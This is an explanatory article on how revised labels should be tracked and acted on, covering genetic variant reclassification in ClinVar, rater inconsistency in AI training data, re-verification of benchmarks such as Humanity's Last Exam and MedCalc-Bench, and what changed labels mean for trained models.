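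A new label helps a patient only if someone passes it on. The laboratory normally sends an amended report to the clinician who ordered the test, and the clinician contacts the patient. Updating ClinVar is a separate task. According to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, laboratories are best placed to watch for changes, and clinicians are responsible for telling patients. Under ACMG policy, the clinician, the laboratory and the patient share responsibility for communicating a change.

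Under that arrangement, some patients' health records don't get updated. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) compared the records of 5,158 patients at two US medical centres with ClinVar and found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in the records were out of date. The true share is probably higher, because ClinVar doesn't show changes that laboratories never submitted.

*Imprecision Medicine*, a Brotman Baty Institute news release about the study, reports 26 cases in which the laboratory had updated ClinVar but had told neither the patient nor the clinician. The new classifications were public, but the patients and clinicians had no reason to check them. Andrew Stergachis, who led the work, says in the release that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility".

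Clinicians don't reliably fill the gap. *Reclassification Is All You Missed* (Ravi, Nie et al., 2026) cites a US survey in which 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often recontacted patients. Patients often welcome hearing about a change. *Not Forgotten* (Gupta, Park et al., 2026) reports interviews with 20 patients who had been called about one. They wanted clearer and better-timed communication, but many took the call as a sign that someone was still looking after them. The study could not include patients who were never called.

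Ravi and colleagues tried to find such people on Reddit by using a language model to screen 3.9 million public posts from 32 health communities. The model picked out 11,253 posts in which someone described an earlier genetic result that might since have changed. Most gave too little detail to look up. The researchers could match only 399 to a ClinVar classification, and in 123 of those the current classification seemed to differ from the one at the time of the test.

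Most of the 123 changes the software reported weren't real. It had compared one laboratory's old submission with ClinVar's current aggregate classification. If laboratories already disagreed when the person was tested, it reported a change, such as from "uncertain" to "conflicting". The researchers checked ClinVar's archived monthly releases and found that 78 of the 123 aggregate classifications had stayed the same, while the other 45 had changed or had first appeared in ClinVar after the test. Anyone who studies revisions could make the same mistake by comparing one expert's old opinion with today's combined label.

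The software also drafted a message to each person, though the researchers sent none of them. A clinician reviewed 30 drafts and found that 27 described the change in ClinVar correctly, but only 15 were fit to send. Some gave inconsistent advice about whom to see, and others speculated about what a doctor might do. Drafting these messages by computer may save time, but someone would still need to read them before they are sent.

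### Using revisions to test old confidence

When experts are 90% sure of their classifications, they should be right in about nine of every ten cases that later evidence settles. Revisions can therefore test whether the experts' confidence was justified, even if nobody knew the right answer when they assigned the labels.

Harrison and Rehm tested the 90% threshold for "likely pathogenic" using 36,808 classifications with that label from ClinVar, all made since January 2016. By July 2019 the submitters had changed 796 of them: 625 to pathogenic, 165 to uncertain, and six to benign or likely benign. Whether these changes are consistent with the threshold depends on how one treats the 165 that became uncertain.

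| How to count the changes | Share that proved pathogenic |
|---|---|
| Only those that reached "pathogenic" or "benign" | 99.7% |
| Also count "likely benign" as benign | 99.1% |
| Also assume the 165 will go the way other VUS go | 83.8% |

Harrison and Rehm regard the last figure as a worst case, because a variant that was once "likely pathogenic" is probably more dangerous than the average VUS. Kobayashi says new data confirm Invitae's "likely" classifications 99.9% of the time, which is higher than Harrison and Rehm's best figure. He concludes that the company's geneticists are too cautious by the guideline's standard, and that some of the variants they call uncertain should already be classified as "likely pathogenic" or "likely benign".

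However, 97.8% of the classifications in Harrison and Rehm's study hadn't changed. The test works only if the revised labels are typical of the rest, and they may not be. If a laboratory reopened a case because another patient was found with the variant, that itself suggests the variant is harmful. The safest approach is to re-review every label or a random sample.

The share of upgrades can also differ from the original confidence. Suppose a variant starts at exactly 90% and later either rises to 99% or falls to 50%. For the average to stay at 90%, the variant has to rise about 82% of the time. In ClinVar, 79% of the variants that moved to either "pathogenic" or "uncertain" moved up, which would be close to that figure. But if a typical fall is only to 81%, one evidence point below the threshold, a variant correctly rated at 90% should rise just half the time, and the same 79% would mean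 that laboratories had been too cautious. To interpret a downgrade, we need the new probability as well as the new label.

Comparisons between groups of variants are easier to trust, as long as laboratories choose what to re-review in much the same way for each group. Among the "likely pathogenic" classifications that changed, 89% were upgraded to "pathogenic" for variants expected to disable a gene, compared with 71% for missense variants. The share was 90% for a set of cancer genes and 75% for a set of heart genes. The label "likely pathogenic" therefore seems to have indicated more certainty for some variants than for others.

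The test also requires knowing why each classification changed. If a laboratory downgrades a variant because the rules have changed, we can learn little from the downgrade about how well it judged the old evidence. The reasons are easier to identify when the rules are stable, as in *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS*, where none of the four laboratories significantly changed its criteria during the study.

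Public records often don't make clear why a variant's classification changed. In *A Pilot Meta-research on Evolving Evidence Behind Genetic Variant (Re)Classification*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) checked 339 ClinVar citations for seven *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* variants that Myriad had upgraded from VUS. In 41 cases the cited paper never mentioned the variant, and in another 99 it mentioned the variant without classifying it. Those 99 aren't necessarily a problem, because a paper can provide useful evidence about a variant without classifying it.

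Finally, a later judgment can test the accuracy of the first only if it is better. Two reviews of the same evidence by the same people mostly measure consistency. A laboratory could run a stronger test by waiting several years, drawing 500 "likely pathogenic" variants at random, and asking geneticists who can't see the old labels to classify them again with any new evidence. If that evidence settled all 500 and 450 proved pathogenic, the laboratory could estimate its true accuracy at roughly 87 to 93%. In practice, many variants would still be unsettled, so the laboratory would need a larger sample or a longer wait. At one to two hours per variant, even the first 500 would take 500 to 1,000 hours of expert time.

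## Revising AI training and evaluation labels

Suppose that in January a physician marks the criterion "lists the main warning signs" as met for the chatbot's answer about back pain. In June she grades the same answer again, without seeing her old label, and marks the criterion as not met. As with a reclassified variant, the two labels and their dates don't show why she changed her mind.

| Reason | What might have happened by June | What to do with the January label |
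|---|---|---|
| Inconsistency | She was tired, or the answer was always borderline | Keep both labels, since neither is better |
| Learning | After grading hundreds of answers, she notices that the list omits loss of bladder control | Prefer the June label, and check her other early ones |
| Changed guideline | The developer now requires the list to include that sign | Treat it as correct under the old rule, and regrade every answer the new rule affects |
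| New fact | A study shows that one of the listed signs predicts nothing | Replace it, along with other labels that relied on the same belief |
| Changed view | She now thinks that long lists frighten patients | Keep both, and let the developer choose a policy |

Always keeping the newest label is correct in some of these cases. But when the rater was merely inconsistent, overwriting her old label replaces one guess with another and hides how unsure she was.

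### How often raters repeat their own labels

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI responses, then judged the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. People learn little about a task in three days, so most of the changes were probably inconsistency.

A simple model shows what 68% could mean. Suppose each person has a settled preference and chooses it with probability p each time. The chance of making the same choice twice is then

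p² + (1 − p)² = 0.68, which gives p = 0.80

Under this model, one label in five would be a slip, and two raters with identical tastes would agree only 68% of the time. A developer who sees that much disagreement therefore can't assume that the raters want different things. The model leaves out the option of rating two responses "about the same", and the sample was small. Slight preferences were especially unstable, so the researchers tested their own models only on pairs where someone had called one response "much better".

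Raters may also learn over longer periods. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026), 25 people looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in invented conversations with teenagers. Each person labeled 30 conversations, then about 174 others, and then relabeled the first 30 from scratch a few weeks after starting.

| Krippendorff's alpha | Experts | Non-experts | Everyone |
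|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's earlier and later labels | 0.514 | 0.394 | 0.442 |
| Different people, first round | 0.383 | 0.290 | 0.319 |
| Different people, last round | 0.405 | 0.286 | 0.327 |

The experts were psychologists and communication specialists, and the others were teachers, parents and adolescents. People kept an average of 65% of their original labels per technique. They kept 75% for "door-in-the-face", which means making a huge request so that the real one seems modest, but only 41% for the vaguer "liking".

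Some of the raters' changes look like learning. Raters often replaced "liking" with a more specific technique, and the later labels were slightly better for training. A language model given 30 labeled examples scored 0.521 with the early labels and 0.536 with the later ones, where 1 is a perfect match. But Markiewicz and colleagues scored the model against labels that the same people had produced between the two rounds, after a session that cleared up misunderstandings. The later labels may have scored higher because they shared more of the raters' new habits. Agreement between different people barely changed, so the evidence for learning is modest, though stronger for the experts.

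A rater can be inconsistent even when applying categories they designed. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled what each segment did in the story, using labels the expert had created. The expert did this three times for each myth, five weeks to ten months apart. Agreement between rounds (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for where the segments began but only 0.17 to 0.29 for their labels. The study had only one rater. That rater worked from category names without written definitions, so a detailed guideline might have helped.

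Raters are more consistent on some tasks. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people who scored the same pair of responses twice changed their scores by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, even though the researchers reversed the order of the responses.

The direction of label changes can help separate inconsistency from a change in standard. Random slips should go both ways about equally often, while a new standard pushes labels in one direction. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, reports both patterns. When two annotators unknowingly labeled 80 items twice, they kept 61 and 67 of their labels. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four away from it, which looks like inconsistency. Among items from one group of papers, the second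 annotator called 5.6% annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was steady within each batch, but the annotator labeled the batches on different days and seems to have become stricter in between.

Raters can also get worse within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) identifies 18 raters in the CIFAR-10H image dataset whose accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of their work. Some of them may have stopped trying.

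Developers could ask raters to relabel a small random sample of items after a few days to measure inconsistency, and another sample after several months to see how much more their labels have changed. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes a tool that can give more weight to raters whose repeat labels match their first ones. Developers should be careful about weighting raters this way, because it would penalise both careless raters and those who had learned to spot a mistake.

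### When the guideline changes

People often learn what a guideline should say by trying to apply it. In 2024, Shankar and colleagues had experts refine their evaluation criteria by grading a language model's outputs. An expert who works this way may have graded the first outputs by criteria she no longer uses.

In *PrionNER*, Dao, Ly and colleagues (2026) marked medical terms in 317 research abstracts about prion diseases, which are rare, fatal brain disorders. They published their old and new labeling rules side by side. At first they didn't count "brain" as an anatomical location or "death" as a complication, but later they counted both. They also moved the names of certain MRI settings from "imaging test" to a separate category. After settling disagreements in the test set, they applied those decisions to the older training labels, which is the right response to a changed rule. But they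 hadn't saved each annotator's original training labels separately, so they couldn't formally compare the two annotators' early labeling.

Whether a new guideline makes old labels obsolete depends on whose judgment the labels were meant to record. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) uses the term "extension" for projects in which raters stand in for the developer. OpenAI's researchers described InstructGPT, an early chatbot-style model, in this way. They wrote the instructions, answered raters' questions about difficult cases, and said they were training the model on their own preferences. In such a project, labels made under an old guideline record a policy the developer has abandoned. If the developer had instead wanted physicians' own opinions, a new guideline would be no reason to discard the old labels.

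### Using disagreement between models to improve the rules

Experts have little time to revise a long guideline, so it helps to know which parts are unclear. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used language models to find out. Their guideline, or codebook, had 29 labels for what tutors do in maths lessons, plus "none". Six models from different companies used an early version to label 6,595 remarks by tutors. The researchers then measured disagreement on each remark:

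disagreement = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c) / log₂ n

where p(c) is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. The result is 0 if all the models agree and 1 if each chooses a different label. A three–three split among six models gives 0.39.

Two education experts then tried three ways of resolving the disagreements. To compare the resulting codebooks, the researchers had the six models apply each one to 4,032 other remarks, combined the models' labels, and checked them against the experts' labels.

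| Codebook | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Early version | 53.4% |
| Revised by a language model alone | 53.1% |
| Experts edited a model's proposed revisions | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered a model's questions about unclear rules | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labeled disputed remarks and gave reasons | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version, after six months | 57.8% |

In the most successful method, each expert labeled 60 remarks in just under three hours. A language model then used their labels and reasons to rewrite 24 entries in the codebook. Editing a model's proposals achieved little, perhaps because the model had to predict which side of each boundary the experts would favor.

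The experts estimated that they had each spent about 300 hours on the original project. They had already done that work when they tried the quick method, and they tried it last, so their results don't show that three hours can replace 300. Newcomers might give reasons that are much less useful.

Once the experts agreed on a test label, they never revisited it, even if they later changed the rule behind it. Some of the 4,032 labels may follow older rules, and models that correctly applied the final codebook would be marked wrong on those. Recording the codebook version for each label would have let He and colleagues check how much this affected the scores.

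### Rechecking Humanity's Last Exam

Benchmarks need revision too. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a widely used set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many academic fields. After outside reviewers reported wrong answers in it, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rechecked the whole exam in two stages.

In the first stage, outside specialists judged the question, the official answer and the explanation separately. Several AI models also tried each question eight times, which helped identify suspicious items. In-house experts then approved 668 questions without changes.

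The second stage dealt with questions that seemed repairable. Two teams of specialists independently proposed corrections, and models suggested others. A final group of experts chose among the proposals or combined them, making as few changes as possible and preserving what each question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions.

The remaining 689 questions went into the uncertain set, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to settle it. The repair stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, so a question could end up in the uncertain set because it belonged to another field.

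Some of HLE's 1,143 revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, so these counts don't mean that nearly half of its answers were wrong. On text questions whose wording or answer had changed, models gained 30 to 40 percentage points. For most models, the gain across all text questions was about 26% as large, so the changes that affected scoring probably involved about a quarter of the text questions.

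Some revisions corrected plain mistakes. One official answer had put the damage behind a patient's eye paralysis in the wrong part of the brain. Others were closer to decisions about what a question meant. In speculative decoding, for example, one AI model drafts text and another decides how much of it to accept. One question was what share would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than 100%, because hardware can round numbers differently in the two steps. The revised answer is exactly 100%, which is correct in theory, though an engineer could defend the original.

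Zhai and colleagues summarise the average rise in scores as 7 to 10 points. Their full results for text questions, from models available in early 2026, are:

| Model | Original HLE | HLE-Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% |
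| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% |

The higher scores don't prove that the revisions were right, because models helped to find suspicious questions and suggested repairs. If the experts tended to accept the models' answers, scores would have risen even where the original answer was correct. The researchers work for Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but Qwen3-Max gained less than the average model, so the revision doesn't seem to have favoured it. An independent team could recheck a random sample of the revised questions without seeing the old or new answers.

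### Why scores need a label version

Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.2 on both the original HLE and HLE-Verified, but comparing Gemini's 40.4% on the original with GPT-5.2's 43.3% on HLE-Verified would make GPT-5.2 look better. Subtracting a fixed number of points wouldn't make scores from the two versions comparable, because the models' gains ranged from 7.8 to 11.5 points.

Changing only the labels can make an even larger difference. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) rechecked MedCalc-Bench, which asks models to calculate medical risk scores from patients' notes. Its developers had created the labels with help from GPT-4. Ye and colleagues estimate that at least 27% of the 1,047 test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate from the note. They graded the same outputs from four recent models against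 the original and new labels, and accuracy was 16 to 23 points higher with the new labels.

The new labels came from five copies of one AI model, which could all make the same mistakes. To check the labels, physicians worked out the answers to 50 questions on which the old and new labels differed most. The new labels matched the physicians' answers on 37 questions and the old labels on 10, so about a quarter of the new labels for these questions still seemed to be wrong.

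Old versions of a benchmark can also stay in use. MedCalc-Bench's developers have released two updates, but most published scores use the original labels. Ye and colleagues had to try to reproduce the scores Anthropic reported in January 2026 to work out that the company had probably used the original version. A version number next to each score would have made this unnecessary.

When only the answer key changes, a developer who saved a model's outputs can easily regrade them. When the question changes, as in some HLE repairs, the model has to answer it again, which may be impossible if the company has withdrawn the model.

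### What a changed label means for a trained model

When labels change, a developer can retrain the model, build a new reward model, or change the written rules that some models read as they work. The developer can't amend a trained model the way a laboratory amends a patient's report, because training blends the effects of thousands of labels into the model's parameters.

Retraining on better labels can help, but the gain depends on what the developer measures. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, one on the old MedCalc labels and one on the new, and kept everything else the same.

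| Test | Old labels | New labels |
|---|---|---|
| 50 questions answered by physicians | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| 887 questions graded with the new labels | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The 13.5-point gap comes from questions chosen because the two sets of labels disagreed strongly on them. The larger test favours the model that had learned from similar labels. On three related medical tests, the advantage shrank to about 1 point. Each set of labels apparently had only one training run, so luck could also have affected the results.

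Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, found gains of a few points in a different field, software repair. They trained a model to fix software and rewarded attempts that passed hidden tests. In 55% of the 2,001 tasks they judged, a test rejected some correct fixes. For example, one task asked for a warning message without specifying the wording, but the test required the original programmers' exact sentence.

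In one experiment, models were trained on either 512 original tasks or 512 checked tasks of similar difficulty, with three runs for each set. Models trained on the checked tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, produced no such gain. Many of those tasks were faulty, but they had almost no effect on training because the model had no successful attempts to learn from. The errors that affected training were in tasks that the model sometimes solved.

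Only 42 of the 512 checked tasks had a corrected description, so the experiment mainly shows the benefit of replacing faulty tasks. Correcting faulty tasks was also difficult, as only 184 of Zhang and colleagues' 588 attempted repairs passed their checks. In nearly every attempt, they left the tests unchanged and added the missing requirement to the task.

Each of their training runs for a model with only 9 billion parameters involved 10,240 attempts to fix software (80 rounds of 16 tasks, with eight attempts per task). Neither study shows how much retraining a frontier model would cost or how much it would help.

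A new reward model should be cheaper to train than a new chatbot, but it doesn't change a chatbot already trained on the old reward model's scores. The developer has to train the chatbot again with the new scores.

Developers may also struggle to tell whether the new reward model is better. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 10% of a reward model's training pairs, and its accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A developer could correct the same number of labels and see almost no improvement in overall accuracy. The swaps were random, though, so many of their effects would have cancelled out. A changed guideline moves many labels in the same direction, which could alter the chatbot's behaviour much more. A better test would be the reward model's accuracy on a held-out set of items affected by the new rule.

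Some developers try to correct labels automatically. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) compares methods that use AI judges or reward models to find suspicious preference labels, then delete or reverse them. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adjusts only the labels that the model being trained contradicts. People or judges preferred a chatbot trained this way, with 10 to 30% of the labels reversed, to one trained on clean labels by the standard method.

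After a guideline changes, these methods could reverse labels that correctly follow the new rule. If 95% of the labels still follow the old rule, the 5% that follow the new one will look like mistakes. The developer should separate the labels by guideline version before using these methods.

**Changing the written rules** is the quickest option when a model reads them each time it labels or grades something. He and colleagues raised accuracy from 53.4% to 64.9% this way, without retraining any of the six models. A developer could also correct a rubric and have an automated grader mark all the saved answers again. But a chatbot trained on the old labels will keep what it learned from them. Its developer could add the new rule to its instructions, though the tutoring study didn't test whether that would work.

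A few inconsistent labels probably don't justify retraining. A reversed safety rule might, especially if the chatbot is still following the old one.

### What a label record should contain

To choose among these options, a developer needs to know which labels changed, why, and which models were trained on them. The record for the back-pain answer could look like this.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
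| Item | Answer A to the back-pain question, warning-signs criterion, wording version 1 |
| Current label | Not met |
| Superseded label | Met |
| Rater | Physician 2 both times |
| Dates | 14 January and 9 June 2026 |
| Guideline version | 1.3 in January, 2.0 in June |
| Reason for the change | The list must now include loss of bladder control |
| Scope | Every answer about back pain |
| Used in | Reward model 7, chatbot versions 3.1 and 3.2, benchmark scores from January to May |

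Some projects already keep partial records of how their labels and labeling rules change. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures*, require every label in their project on Chinese court judgments to be traceable to a guideline version. Major rule changes must have a date and a scope, and the records of settled disagreements are also versioned. HLE-Verified records whether the question, answer or explanation changed, with a short note on why. Neither description includes a list of the models trained on each label.

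Most of the fields take little work, because software can fill in the dates, versions and old labels. Developers could also record the models automatically by numbering each release of a dataset and storing that number with every model trained on that release.

A person has to give the reason for a changed label, and may not know it. Some of the raters Markiewicz and colleagues interviewed noticed that their judgments had changed but couldn't fully explain why. The form should allow "unknown" as an answer, and the developer could ask the rater to label the item a third time a few days later. If the rater returns to the January label, the June one may have been a slip.
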